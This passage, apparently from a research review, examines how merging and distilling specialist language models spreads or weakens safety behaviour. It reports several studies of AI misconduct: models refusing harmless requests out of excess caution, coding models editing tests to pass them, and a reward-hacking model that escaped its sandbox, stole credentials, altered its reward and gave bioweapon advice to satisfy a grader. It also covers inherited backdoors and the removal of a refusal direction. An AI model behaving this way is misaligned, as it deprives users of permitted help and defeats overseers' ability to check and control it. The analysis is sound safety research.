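Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much training in one domain helps the others. Training on mathematics raised science scores by about five points, almost as much as training on science did. The task vectors for mathematics and science also pointed in slightly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 in one model and 0.05 in the other, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. The similarity was within about 0.002 of zero for every pair that included instruction-following or tool use. In a merge, the science and coding specialists therefore add to the mathematics specialist's gains, while the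 instruction specialist gets no such help and keeps only about 60 per cent of its gain on IFBench. Instruction training also lowered the 4B model's tool-use score by 9.8 points.

Wu and colleagues did not include a safety specialist. If a safety specialist's weight changes are as unrelated to mathematics and coding as the instruction specialist's, merging would weaken what it had learned, while distillation would preserve more of it. But its over-refusal is also learned, so either method might preserve or weaken that too.

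The methods differ more clearly in compute than in average scores. Training five specialists for the 4B model took 5,220 GPU-hours. Merging them took minutes, while MOPD took another 741 GPU-hours. Mixed training needs no specialists and took 3,042 GPU-hours. None of the three methods enabled the model to solve competition problems that the starting model couldn't. When each model had 32 attempts at a problem, the differences disappeared.

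### One teacher drowning out another

*Open-MOPD* found that plain multi-teacher distillation did much worse than task arithmetic with a 3-billion-parameter model and specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction-following. The distilled student recovered only 35.6 per cent of the specialists' gains, compared with 71.7 per cent for task arithmetic, 49.3 per cent for mixed reinforcement learning and 32.9 per cent for averaging weights. Three separate students, each with one teacher, together recovered 88.0 per cent, so the teachers did not cause the shortfall.

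The main cause was the difference in answer length. The loss summed the differences over all tokens, so a teacher's influence depended on how much text it scored. Answers to instruction-following prompts are short, while mathematics and coding answers can run to thousands of tokens. Instruction-following made up 20.3 per cent of the prompts but only 0.99 per cent of the tokens the student learned from. The shared student scored 6.2 points below the single-teacher student on instruction-following and 1.9 points below it on mathematics.

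Giving each domain a fixed share of the training signal was not enough, because the student caught up with some teachers sooner than others and then kept training on domains where it had little left to learn. The full Open-MOPD method balances the token shares, shifts weight towards the domains with the largest remaining gap, and recalculates the student's probabilities before every update. It recovered 83.4 per cent of the gains. The loss used by Ma and colleagues averages over the tokens of each answer before combining answers, so long answers don't count for more. This may be one reason plain MOPD did better in their experiment.

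A safety teacher could easily have little influence in the same way, because refusals are short. If half the prompts produced refusals of 100 tokens and the other half produced solutions of 10,000, the safety teacher would supply about 1 per cent of the training signal. A student that ends up less cautious than its safety teacher may have received little signal from it, without having learned anything bad from the capability specialist.

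### Merging before and during distillation

Merging and imitation can also be combined. Kim and colleagues add specialists' task vectors during distillation, and they tested several ways of timing the merge. Their five specialists, in medicine, law, finance, instruction-following and tool use, all started from the same 4-billion-parameter checkpoint.

| How the student was prepared | Specialists' gains recovered |
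|---|---|
| No merging | 42.8% |
| Equal merge before distillation | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' text before distillation | 59.0% |
| Final merge weights applied before distillation | 79.0% |
| Merge weights increased during distillation | 86.9% |
| Final merge weights applied after distillation | 23.3% |

Merging works better before distillation because the student can only learn from the text it writes. A merged student starts out behaving a little like each specialist, so its text gives the specialists something useful to score. Adding the same task vectors after distillation disturbs weights that have already adapted. One tool-use test accounts for more than half of the advantage of gradual merging (the difference between 53.8 and 86.9). The student scored 69.3 per cent on that test with gradual merging, compared with 11.4 per cent after an equal merge.

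Merging also helps when the specialists have moved far from their common checkpoint. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used six specialists that had each gone through large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The best weight merge recovered 42.3 per cent of the specialists' gains, compared with 30.0 per cent for plain MOPD and 79.8 per cent for the method of Kim and colleagues. MOPD lowered the student's score on business tasks for agents from 72.9 to 69.3, although the specialist for those tasks scored 74.6.

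Liang and colleagues reached 97.0 per cent by starting from an average of the checkpoint and all six specialists. They trained mainly on prompts that a specialist could solve and the checkpoint could not, and gave each specialist equal weight. They also used a frozen copy of the merged model as a teacher, to keep the student from drifting. These percentages magnify small differences, because the specialists' average lead over the checkpoint was only 3.6 points. In the five-domain setting of Kim and colleagues, the new method's lead was also much smaller, 97.5 per cent against 94.1.

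Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, found that most of the gain from combining five specialists in image tasks came from merging them. An equal merge averaged 67.6 before any distillation and 69.8 after 50 updates, while using the best specialist in each domain averaged 70.9. A student that started from the base model reached only 66.5 after 50 updates and needed 200 to match the merge's score before distillation. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) also starts from a merge, then gives more weight to the domains where the specialist still outperforms the student.

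Starting from a merged model can bring in the specialists' faults. In distillation, the developer chooses the prompts on which each specialist teaches, but a merge applies each specialist's weight changes to every prompt, including those on which the developer would never have let that specialist teach. Later distillation might remove an unwanted habit that came with the merge, but only if some teacher supervises the prompts on which the habit appears.

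### What merging does to safety

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe. Newer experiments suggest that the outcome depends on what the other models contain and how large their weight changes are.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, used models trained on harmful medical or financial advice. Such models also become *broadly misaligned*, giving harmful answers to questions on unrelated subjects. They merged the model trained on bad medical advice with either the one trained on risky financial advice or a harmless model. They scaled the harmless model's weight changes to the same size as the first model's. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained after merging. For the misaligned partner,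 100 per cent represents a weighted average of the two parents' rates.

| Partner's share of the merge | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | 78% | 37% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner | 77% | 19% | 1% |

Merging the misaligned model equally with a harmless one removed nearly all the broad misalignment, but merging cannot reduce a fault that both models share. Specialists trained from the same checkpoint probably share many errors, which merging them would leave in place.

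Behaviour that training had taught directly survived merging better than broad misalignment did. When the harmless partner made up 40 per cent of the Qwen merge, 37 per cent of the harmful medical advice remained, compared with 10 per cent of the broad misalignment. Over 56 comparisons with several harmless partners, the directly trained behaviour survived significantly better in 44 and significantly worse in none. A developer who checked a merged model only with general questions could therefore conclude that it was safe while it still gave dangerous medical advice. Reward hacking in a coding specialist might survive in the same way, since training rewards it directly, but nobody has tested this here.

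Zhou and Rodolà merged only *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, so the results may not hold for merges of whole models. Size also matters. Without size matching, one strongly aligned partner removed both kinds of harm with only a 10 per cent share of the merge.

Size can also undermine a useful safety skill. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), trained two safety specialists from a 1-billion-parameter model and merged them with equal weight. One specialist graded the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and the other refused attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

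| Model | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% |
| Average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 25.7% |
| DARE and TIES combined | 0.8% | 85.3% | 27.1% |

The merges kept most of the refusal specialist's resistance to attacks and most of its over-refusal, but almost none of the other specialist's ability to grade harm. The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity 0.011), but the refusal specialist had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its weight changes were four to five times as large in every layer. TIES favours larger changes, so where the specialists' changes had opposite signs, it kept the refusal specialist's 73.5 per cent of the time.

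*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes TIES as especially useful for models with conflicting values, because it preserves the dominant alignment signal in each weight. In this experiment, the dominant signal was the cruder behaviour. Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal specialist on the same amount of data as the grading specialist. Averaging still gave only 10.5 per cent grading accuracy, so the amount of data does not fully explain the loss. Combining DARE with TIES raised grading accuracy to 20.0 per cent, but refusals of attacks fell to 29.2 per cent.

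Merging a harmless skill into a safe model does not always make it less safe. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics skill into three models and tested them with 400 harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the starting model complied with 20 per cent of the requests and the safest merge with 9 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 17 and 7 per cent. The researchers attribute most of this apparent improvement to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral-7B complied with 48 per cent before merging and between 51 and 65 per cent afterwards.

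These tests used fixed requests, which missed a weakness in the Qwen merges. When an attacking program searched for text that would make the models comply, the Qwen merges complied 28 to 38 per cent of the time and the Llama merges at most 12 per cent. Qwen's weakness came from the starting model, which complied 48 per cent of the time under the same attack.

Other work merges models to make them safer. *MergeAlign*, the method in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024), adds the weight changes of a general instruction-tuned model to a model specialised in one subject, and gives a better balance of knowledge and safety than either model alone. The direction of the merge matters. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), merging instruction-tuned models back towards their base models lowered their safety scores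 on a test of toxic text towards the base models' level, but hardly changed their knowledge of hazardous subjects. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* reports that merging for alignment can damage the quality of a model's text even when its overall scores improve.

Some abilities may need joint training. Zhou and Rodolà also merged two specialist models that each answered a different kind of question about another model's internal activity. A model trained on both kinds of question had never been trained to uncover a secret word that the other model was hiding, but it did so 23.7 per cent of the time. Neither specialist exceeded 9.5 per cent, and no merge exceeded 12.6 per cent. Recognising a dangerous command in the middle of a coding job could similarly require joint training in safety and coding. If so, merging a chat-trained safety specialist with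 a coding specialist would not produce that ability.

### Experts inside one network

A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many components that developers call experts, but they are different from the specialists discussed so far. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same weights. In a mixture-of-experts layer, there are several parallel subnetworks, the experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores:

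output = Σ g_i E_i(x),

where x is the token's internal representation, E_i is the output of expert i, and g_i is its weight. If a router picks two experts with scores of 2 and 1, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Another layer may choose quite different experts for the same token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model in the comparison by Ma and colleagues, has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

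The experts in a mixture-of-experts model normally train together on one objective, and training encourages the router to use them evenly. An expert may specialize in punctuation or a programming language, or have no specialty that a person could name. It has no reward of its own and cannot answer a prompt by itself, so there is no reason to expect one expert for safety and another for capability.

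Developers can, however, combine specialist models into one model that routes between them as experts. *Branch-Train-MiX*, a method from 2024, starts with copies of one model and trains each copy on a different domain. It then places the copies' feed-forward layers (the parts that process each token separately) side by side as experts and averages the remaining weights, including the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. The combined model needs further training so that its routers learn which expert to use.

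In such a model, the experts at first correspond to domains, but the separation is incomplete because the averaged layers mix the specialists, as in any merge, and later training changes the experts. Another approach, which Wu and colleagues mention, keeps a separate adapter for each specialist and routes between them. One specialist's faults then cannot alter another's weights, but the specialists' strengths also stay separate. If the router sends a harmful request in a coding job to the coding specialist, the safety specialist never processes it. With distillation into one student, caution learned on one kind of prompt may carry over to another.

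Researchers have also begun to study whether particular experts are responsible for refusals. *SAFEx* (2025) presents a method for identifying safety-critical experts, and *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studies how to change refusals in such models. One test is to switch off a few experts and count how many harmful requests the model still refuses. A sharp drop would show that refusal depends on those experts, and that someone with access to the weights could easily disable it. The experts might still have other functions, and they might not be able to make another model refuse.

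Refusal can depend on a small part of a model, even one without experts. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and found the main direction in which each layer's weights differed. Removing that direction from the original raised its compliance with harmful requests from 20 to 64 per cent, but lowered its score only from 80 to 79 per cent on school mathematics and from 74 to 73 per cent on general knowledge. So safety and capability can be largely separate in the weights even when one network has learned both.

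But keeping a component does not guarantee keeping its function. Choudhary and colleagues identified the attention heads (small units in the attention layers) that their grading specialist needed. After merging, 49 to 65 per cent of these heads were still among those the merged model needed, yet the model could no longer grade harm reliably.

Distillation compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, which do not show which experts or directions produced them. If two teachers give identical probabilities, a student receives the same signal from either, even if one uses a few experts to refuse and the other uses the whole network. If that signal includes refusing harmless requests, the student will learn to refuse them, however neatly the teacher's weights separate safety from everything else.

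## Failures copied on the prompts a specialist teaches

Some of a specialist's faults appear on the same prompts it is supposed to teach. A safety specialist may refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects, and a coding specialist may cheat on the tests in coding tasks. Routing prompts by subject cannot separate these faults from the specialist's skills.

### Caution that grows in the student

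*Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a teacher becomes too cautious. As in OPSA, the teacher and student were copies of one model, here Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads images as well as text. Only the teacher received a *constitution*, a set of written principles for recognising risky requests and answering them safely. Distillation used reverse KL and about 9,000 prompts covering both safety and general tasks, including 300 meant to discourage over-refusal.

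The principles alone made the teacher's answers shorter, less varied and more like refusals, and distillation strengthened these effects. When a user asked about training circus elephants, the original model described the methods and warned that they were abusive. The distilled student said it could not help, condemned the practice in general terms and offered to talk about sanctuaries.

The table compares several ways of training the model. Judges compared each version's answers with the original model's, so the original scores 50 on the first two measures. VLSBench measures safety on hazardous requests, and the last column shows compliance with safe requests from another test, VLGuard.

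| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Judged safer | Judged more helpful | Safety on VLSBench | Compliance on VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.6 | 95.0 |
| Taught by the model with principles | 64.5 | 25.0 | 99.5 | 96.6 |
| Same, with some forward KL added | 50.8 | 45.9 | 68.5 | 95.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 63.8 | 50.7 | 100.0 | 51.8 |
| Taught by a recalibrated teacher | 77.8 | 81.3 | 98.8 | 94.8 |

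The distilled student's helpfulness score fell by half, although the student still complied with nearly all of VLGuard's safe requests. The damage showed up mainly as poorer answers, so a developer who only counted refusals on that test would have missed it.

Wen and colleagues argue that in practice reverse KL exaggerates the teacher's caution, because it heavily penalises long explanations and other text that the teacher rarely writes. Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain restored most of the helpfulness, which supports their argument, but it also removed nearly all the safety gain. But the student's helpfulness fell even further, to 14.4, when the teacher received a reference answer instead of principles, so some of the damage may come from giving a teacher any information that the student lacks.

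Wen and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation for the loss of helpfulness. They treat risk and expressiveness as two directions in a space of possible answers, with a correlation ρ between them. If ρ is zero, the student can reduce risk without becoming less expressive. If ρ is negative, expressiveness falls along with risk in their formula. At ρ = −0.5, for example, it falls half as much. They assume the negative correlation, so their explanation describes how caution could spread but doesn't prove that it spreads this way.

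They correct the teacher before distillation by fine-tuning it, with the principles in its prompt, on two kinds of answer. The first kind comes from the original model and trains the teacher to answer in its usual way even when it is given the principles. The second comes from stronger models that were also given the principles. The original model rewrites these answers, and the researchers select rewrites to match its usual answer lengths. The corrected teacher then supervises the student as before, but is given the principles only on safety prompts.

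The new student did much better on helpfulness and lost little general ability. It scored 72.7 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, compared with 74.8 for the original model and 57.3 after GRPO. But it was less safe on hazardous VLGuard requests than the student of the uncorrected teacher, scoring 81.1 against 91.7. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher for five passes through the data instead of two, the student's safety score in the comparison with the original model fell from 77.8 to 55.7. Leaving out the original model's own answers reduced the MathVista score to 64.6.

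The caution in these experiments came from written principles, whereas a separately trained safety specialist's caution is in its weights. Before distillation, Reflection similarly reduced the tendency of Beam's alignment teacher to ask unnecessary questions. Correcting a teacher beforehand is harder in mutual distillation because a developer would have to check the safety specialist for new over-refusal after every round.

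Such checks can miss other faults. Luo, Qi and colleagues found in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) that a student distilled from a safety teacher can improve on ordinary safety tests and still inherit hidden harmful behaviour. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that some of a teacher's properties transfer more easily than others, and warns against relying on distillation to remove hidden ones.

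### Repetition that the teacher scores highly

A student can also acquire a fault that its teacher rarely shows. In the collapse that Cui and colleagues studied, Qwen3-4B taught the untuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which began writing overlong, repetitive answers. Training raised the student's accuracy on three mathematics competitions from 0.2 to 5.4 per cent, far below the teacher's 19.6 per cent.

Cui and colleagues could see the problem before training began. They sorted the untrained student's answers into ten groups by the teacher's average score. With JustRL-1.5B, a teacher that worked well for its own student, the higher-scoring groups had more correct answers and shorter ones. With Qwen3-4B, almost none of the highest-scoring answers were correct, and many more were overlong or repetitive. Only 4.2 per cent of the student's answers were severely repetitive at the start, but distillation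 made such answers common. The larger Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave high scores to similar answers, so a stronger teacher would not necessarily have prevented the collapse.

*Mismatch Matters* (2026) helps explain why repetition scores well. Once a sentence has appeared several times, both models assign a high probability to another repetition, so their predictions become similar. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher 63-fold. Since the average score is the negative of this divergence, a score of −0.2 per token for ordinary reasoning would rise to about −0.003. Cui and colleagues point out that when most scores are negative, the text with the least negative scores becomes relatively more likely.

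Two specialists that teach each other could fail in the same way. If one starts to repeat itself, the other may give the repetition a high score just because it is predictable. The overlap in their likely tokens would rise, and a developer might take that as a sign that the exchange was working.

Ignoring answers that reach the length limit had helped with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. It also raised the student's average score by 2.58 points with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and by only 0.51 points with Qwen3-8B, where the student did worse on two of the four tests. But the method discards a lot of data, and with Qwen3-4B only about 10 per cent of the student's answers still contributed to training. Cui and colleagues had more success starting from a version of the student that had already learned from example solutions. This version rarely wrote the bad answers that the teacher favoured, and after distillation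 it averaged 16.38 per cent, about three points more than the untuned student reached when training ignored overlong answers.

Neither remedy addresses over-refusal. A length limit catches answers that never end, but a student that refuses too often tends to write short ones. And if the student has already learned to refuse too often, it produces many refusals for its safety teacher to reinforce.

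### From reward hacking to wider misconduct

A capability specialist that cheats its tests can pass on the cheating, and possibly worse behaviour that develops from it. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an Anthropic study of how this behaviour develops, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model about the size of the company's Opus models on 80 production environments with rewards they knew were exploitable. They consider this a plausible picture of a normal training run by a developer who makes no serious effort to prevent or detect reward hacking.

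After learning to hack its rewards, the model also behaved in ways its training tasks had not directly taught. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to alter its own reward function, and to satisfy a grader, it gave advice on building biological weapons. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

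The model's written reasoning was strongly focused on satisfying the grader or getting a high score. This suggests that it had learned to seek reward in general and then did so by new means. But when there was no clear grader, or no way to gain reward by misbehaving, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage, and they report that normal alignment tests gave little sign that anything was wrong.

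*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned some reward hacks, and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, without becoming broadly misaligned. It contrasts this with a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found strong, consistent misalignment after training in the company's production coding environments. Their training also included fine-tuning on synthetic documents, while the later experiment used only reinforcement learning.

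*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose as models began to hack their rewards, but did not rise in models that never learned to hack. The remedy that worked best was *inoculation prompting*, which adds a statement to the training prompts that hacking is acceptable in that context. Models trained this way still hacked, but were otherwise about as well aligned as models that had never learned to. Training a model on synthetic documents expressing the same idea led it to profess the belief, even under adversarial questioning, but it still became misaligned.

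A capability specialist trained with inoculation prompting might still use hacks, which a student would learn by imitating it. The student's prompts might lack the statement that protected the specialist. It is unknown whether the student would then develop the wider misconduct.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a student inherits reward hacking from its teacher. The closest evidence concerns ordinary working habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose recorded work it was trained to imitate. The student used all the teacher's types of action but varied its choices less. Its successful and failed attempts resembled the teacher's tool use to almost the same degree (0.204 and 0.193), so it had apparently copied the habits whether or not they helped. A student could pick up reward hacking,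 such as editing the tests instead of fixing the program, in the same way, at least when it learns from the teacher's own records.

In on-policy distillation, the effect of a hacking teacher depends largely on whether the student already hacks occasionally. If the student sometimes writes a program that recognises the tests, the teacher will score that program highly and make the hack more common. The sampled-token version of the loss has little to reinforce if the student never writes such a program. The experiment with a compromised SQL teacher doesn't show whether a student without the teacher's fault would learn it, because its student had the same fault from the start.

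Routing could also leave the wider misconduct uncorrected. Qi and colleagues' model misbehaved mainly when a grader and a way to gain reward were visible. Those conditions are most likely in coding and other agentic work, whose prompts a developer would normally route to the capability specialist. A safety specialist used only on conversations would rarely supervise the student in those conditions.

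The surest protection is a capability specialist that has not learned to hack. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) cites a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But Anthropic warns in its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents that reward hacking becomes harder to prevent as models advance. The company's checks before release had not revealed how severely misaligned its models were. A developer may therefore have to distil from specialists with undetected hacks.

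### Checking the teacher's signal against the result

If a task has a known right answer, the developer can compare the teacher's judgement with it. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, do this with a method called RA-OPD (reward-aligned on-policy distillation). For each answer of T tokens, they average the teacher's scores:

G = (1/T) Σ (log π_T − log π_S).

A separate program sets R to 1 if the final answer is correct and to 0 if it is wrong. Training keeps the answer only if

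(2R − 1)G ≥ 0.

It drops correct answers that are less probable under the teacher than under the student, and wrong answers that are more probable under the teacher. It leaves the token scores in the remaining answers unchanged.

The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests, or on three coding tests in the last row.

| Student | Before distillation | Ordinary on-policy distillation | RA-OPD |
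|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 21.77 | 40.68 | 45.88 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 26.30 | 44.34 | 49.43 |
| R1-Distill-7B, mathematics | 60.55 | 64.43 | 69.34 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, coding | 15.81 | 55.04 | 58.97 |

The check also adds little training time, because it uses answers and probabilities that distillation needs anyway. In one comparison, the total rose from 4.38 to 4.48 hours.

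RA-OPD dropped 49 per cent of the answers with Qwen3-8B-Base and 68 per cent with R1-Distill-7B. G was negative for 94 and 92 per cent of all answers, so wrong answers with a positive G can have made up at most about 6 and 8 per cent of all answers. Nearly nine in ten of the dropped answers must therefore have been correct ones with a negative G, so the high drop rates are not evidence that teachers are often badly wrong.

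A negative G is weak evidence that the teacher disfavours an answer, because the student's own text scores below zero on average whenever the two models differ. RA-OPD mainly stopped training from making the student's correct answers less likely. Most of what remained was wrong answers with a negative G.

The dropped answers were still useful. When Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on them alone, it scored 43.41, less than a point below ordinary distillation. Dropping only the correct answers with a negative G gave 45.31, and dropping only the wrong answers with a positive G gave 45.83. Dropping both groups gave 49.43, a much larger gain than the two separate gains combined.

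### Why the check suits mathematics better than safety

A mathematics problem has a reference answer that does not depend on either model. Coding tests are also independent of the teacher, but when the teacher has learned to cheat them, its preference agrees with the test result, and RA-OPD keeps the example.

Conversations are harder still. The table shows what RA-OPD would do in five cases if the developer applied it to conversations and counted any harmless answer as correct.

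| Student's answer | Result of the check | Teacher's average score | RA-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution to a mathematics problem | Fails | Positive | Drops it |
| Program that cheats its tests | Passes | Positive | Keeps it and reinforces it |
| Harmful answer | Fails | Negative | Keeps it and discourages it |
| Refusal of a harmless question | Passes | Positive | Keeps it and reinforces it |
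| Useful answer to a harmless question | Passes | Negative | Drops it |

The last case shows that RA-OPD would give some protection against an overcautious teacher, because the teacher could no longer directly make the useful answer less likely. But the teacher could still do so indirectly, by making refusals more likely.

A better check would also require useful answers to harmless questions, but this means identifying which questions are harmless. An overcautious specialist gets this judgement wrong, and a model acting as the judge might make the same mistake. In borderline cases there may be no agreed answer. A request for the fatal dose of a medicine could come from a nurse or from someone planning to hurt themselves, and the text may not show which. If the student gives a dangerous answer, any harm happens later and elsewhere, so the training program cannot detect it the way it detects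 a failed test.

Wen and colleagues trained models using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, without a teacher. Although the reward covered both helpfulness and safety, compliance with VLGuard's safe requests fell from 94.98 to 51.79 per cent for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 97.31 to 55.38 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It hardly changed for InternVL-3.5-8B. A developer who used the same reward to check a teacher's examples could end up keeping those that encourage needless refusals.

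They also combined the reward with distillation. In this version, the reward determines whether training encourages or discourages an answer, and the teacher's scores only adjust how strongly it affects each token. This raised Qwen3-VL-4B's safety score in comparisons with the original model from 77.8 to 84.2, but lowered its helpfulness score from 81.3 to 75.3. The other two models' safety scores fell in the same comparison, from 90.5 to 83.5 and from 84.2 to 81.6. But in mathematics and coding, checking against results raised the average in every setting that Gan and colleagues tested.

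### Weighting teachers by how much they have changed

A developer with several specialists can instead try to follow the most reliable one at each token. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes TrustMOPD, a way to do this without subject labels or known answers. The method assumes that all the specialists came from one checkpoint and that a specialist is most reliable where training has changed it most.

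At each position in the student's text, TrustMOPD measures how far a specialist has moved from the checkpoint. For every token in the vocabulary, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the specialist's probability to the checkpoint's, then subtracts the average of these logarithms over all tokens. The distance, ρ, is the square root of the sum of the squared results.

Some specialists have moved further than others on all kinds of prompts. On mathematics prompts, for example, the coding specialist's average ρ was 6.33, while the mathematics specialist's was only 4.08. TrustMOPD therefore divides each specialist's ρ by that specialist's own average on a sample of prompts to get a score. It then raises each score to a power, normally 7, and rescales the results to get weights that sum to one. If two specialists have scores of 1.5 and 1, the first gets 94 per cent of the weight.

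Sun and colleagues tested the method with specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction-following, using five training runs for each result. On single-subject prompts, the student averaged 30.04 with TrustMOPD, close to the 30.18 it averaged when a developer assigned its teachers by subject. It averaged 27.95 when the specialists were weighted equally, and scored 24.89 before training.

The method is more useful for prompts that need several skills, such as a mathematics problem whose answer must follow a set format. Training on a collection that included such prompts gave an average of 30.41, compared with 27.96 for the best alternative. On problems that combined mathematics with formatting instructions, the mathematics specialist received 51 per cent of the weight, the instruction specialist 38 per cent and the coding specialist 11 per cent. In one example, the mathematics specialist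 had the most influence during the arithmetic, and the instruction specialist had the most during the final explanation and formatting.

This might give a safety specialist more influence during coding work. Suppose a student is about to run a dangerous command in the middle of a coding job, and only the safety specialist has learned to avoid it. The safety specialist would have moved further from the checkpoint at that point, so it should receive more weight even though the prompt is labelled as coding. This might also reduce the problem of a capability specialist overriding refusals on harmful requests, as long as that specialist has hardly changed on such requests.

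But a large change can be a bad one. Sun and colleagues prove that, for an ideally trained specialist, ρ is proportional to how much the choice of next token affects the specialist's reward. The proof holds even when the reward is wrong. If a flawed test gives high reward for cheating, a specialist that has learned to cheat will have a large ρ when it chooses between cheating and solving the problem.

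A safety specialist would have the same problem on harmless questions if its training rewarded refusing them. When it begins to refuse, it may have moved far from the checkpoint while the capability specialist has hardly moved. If their scores were 1.5 and 1, TrustMOPD would give the refusal 94 per cent of the weight. Sun and colleagues did not include a safety specialist, and none of their three specialists scored more than 1.3 points below the untrained student outside its own subject. Their experiments therefore show that TrustMOPD can find the relevant specialist, but do not show whether it can detect that specialist's errors.

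## Traits carried by data that has nothing to do with them

A developer might route prompts by subject to try to keep each specialist's faults from spreading to the other. The capability specialist might teach only on mathematics and code, and the safety specialist only on harmful requests. Routing can't stop faults that show on those same prompts, such as cheating on coding tests, and it may not stop other faults either. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a student can acquire a teacher's preferences, and even its harmful habits, from text that shows no sign of either.

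### Owls in number sequences

Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In their best-known experiment, they told a model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything other than numbers, which removed 23 to 38 per cent of the data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). They then trained a fresh copy of the same model, which never saw the owl instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and it became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Program code and step-by-step reasoning carried traits in the same way, and misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment.

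Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. They asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each, and counted the answers that mentioned the teacher's favourite animal. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. Students of a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent, but a preference for dolphins did not transfer.

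In the original experiments, transfer largely failed when the teacher and student had different base models. This suggests that the numbers carry traces of one particular set of weights, rather than a coded reference to owls that any capable model might learn to read. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) found these traces in a small share of the tokens, at points where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. Leaving those tokens out of the student's training removed the effect.

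### Why imitation on any subject can carry a trait

A short mathematical argument shows why a shared starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the weights of the shared checkpoint and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights, where Δ is a small change from training. For any input, let J be the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On that input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ.

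The student starts at θ₀ and takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference between the two sets of outputs. The gradient is −JᵀJΔ, so a step of size η changes the student's weights by

δ = η JᵀJΔ.

The inner product of this change with Δ shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

Δ · δ = η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the loss is a KL divergence, an extra matrix appears between Jᵀ and J, but the product still cannot be negative.

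Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a network with two weights, a and b. The numbers the network writes depend only on a, and its preference for owls is b − a. A training step that strengthens the teacher's preference for owls changes its weights by (−1, 1), which also changes the numbers it writes. A student that imitates only those numbers might lower a by 0.1, which raises its own preference for owls by 0.1. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that when the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough imitation step on any data cannot make the student worse by the measure the teacher trained on.

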